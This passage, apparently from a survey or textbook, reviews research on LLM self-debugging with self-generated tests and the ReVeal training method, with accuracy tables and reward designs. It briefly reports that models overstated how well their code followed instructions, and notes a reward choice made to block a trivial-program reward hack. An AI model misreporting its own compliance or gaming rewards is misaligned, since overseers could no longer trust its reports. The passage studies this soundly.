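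Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the damage. Four models wrote ten tests for each problem, ran their programs on them, and revised any program that failed, up to two times. The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval with a stricter set of tests:

| Model | First attempt | After revision with the benchmark's tests | After revision with its own tests |
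|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

On this benchmark, between 85% and 90% of the expected results the models wrote were right. But one wrong result is enough to send a correct program for revision, and only 45% to 59% of the test sets had no wrong results. GPT-4o had the 59%, but it would have had only about a third if its mistakes had been spread evenly. They were concentrated on certain problems, which would happen if the model had misread those tasks.

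On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after it revised its programs once using tests it had written itself. Most of its first programs for the medium and hard problems were wrong, so a failed test more often meant that the program had a real fault. Nearly all the gain came from the medium problems. The other three models didn't improve overall because they broke too many correct programs on the easy problems.

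Models sometimes scored higher when they were told less about a failure. The scores in the table come from revisions in which the model received the failed test, including the expected result. When Claude was told only that its program had failed, its final score was 86.6% instead of 79.3%. If the expected result is wrong, a model that tries to match it will change correct code.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing the expected results. They ran each program on the model's own inputs, showed the model how the variables changed, and had it judge whether the steps made sense. Claude's score on HumanEval fell by only 1.8 points. On LiveCodeBench all four models gained, but by at most 1.6 points after two rounds, which is small enough to be mostly chance. The values came from a real run, so they accurately showed what the program did, but the model still had to work out what the program should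 have done.

Some requirements, such as an instruction to avoid a certain library, don't show up in a program's behaviour. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that models overestimated how well their code followed such instructions, and could state an instruction correctly in a plan while violating it in the code. A simple script that searches the code for the forbidden library is more reliable than the model's own report.

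### Training a model to write code and tests together

If poor tests limit self-correction, training might help models write better ones. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a program and then write tests for it. A Python interpreter runs the tests and returns the results to the model, which revises the program and the tests until the program passes or the model runs out of turns.

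The training data were about 11,000 contest problems with official tests and a reference solution known to be correct. In addition to a reward for the final program, the model received one after each step:

- **For a revised program**, the reward is the improvement in the share of official tests that it passes. Going from 40% to 70% earns 1.5 points, and going backwards costs points.
- **For a set of tests**, the reward is the share that the reference solution passes, so a test with a wrong expected result lowers it.

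The reward for a better program also counts towards the tests written just before it, since those tests may have exposed the fault. The reward for valid tests doesn't count towards the program, because the model could then earn reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

During ReVeal's training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the stronger of its two versions solved 36.9% of problems on the first attempt, 39.5% by the third turn and 42.4% by the nineteenth, although it had trained with no more than three turns. The same base model reached 36.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Almost all of ReVeal's advantage therefore came from revision, since its first attempts were only 0.4 percentage points better.

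Jin and colleagues report that revision fixed 10.56% of the wrong programs ($rc$ in the formula) and broke 0.18% of the right ones ($fd$). These rates would give a final accuracy of 43.5%, about a point above the one reported, so the paper's numbers don't quite agree. Even so, the very low rate of breakage is the most important difference from the earlier experiments. At these rates, revision would help any model whose initial accuracy is below about 98%, compared with 55% in the first example. However, a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch.

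The detailed rewards contributed little. With the weaker version, rewarding only the final program gave 37.5%, and adding rewards for each step gave 38.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from letting the model practise the whole cycle with a real interpreter. Because one ReVeal answer can use up to 19 turns, it's also unclear how it would compare with ordinary sampling given the same amount of computation, the comparison that Olausson and colleagues insisted on.

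During training, a reference solution filters out invalid tests before they can mislead the model. The trained model has no reference solution for a new problem, so it has to treat all its tests as valid. ReVeal therefore needs outside feedback in training so that the model can work without most of it later. Contest problems make that feedback easy to get, because each has an exact specification and a known solution. Much everyday programming has neither, and a model that misunderstands a vague request can write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong.
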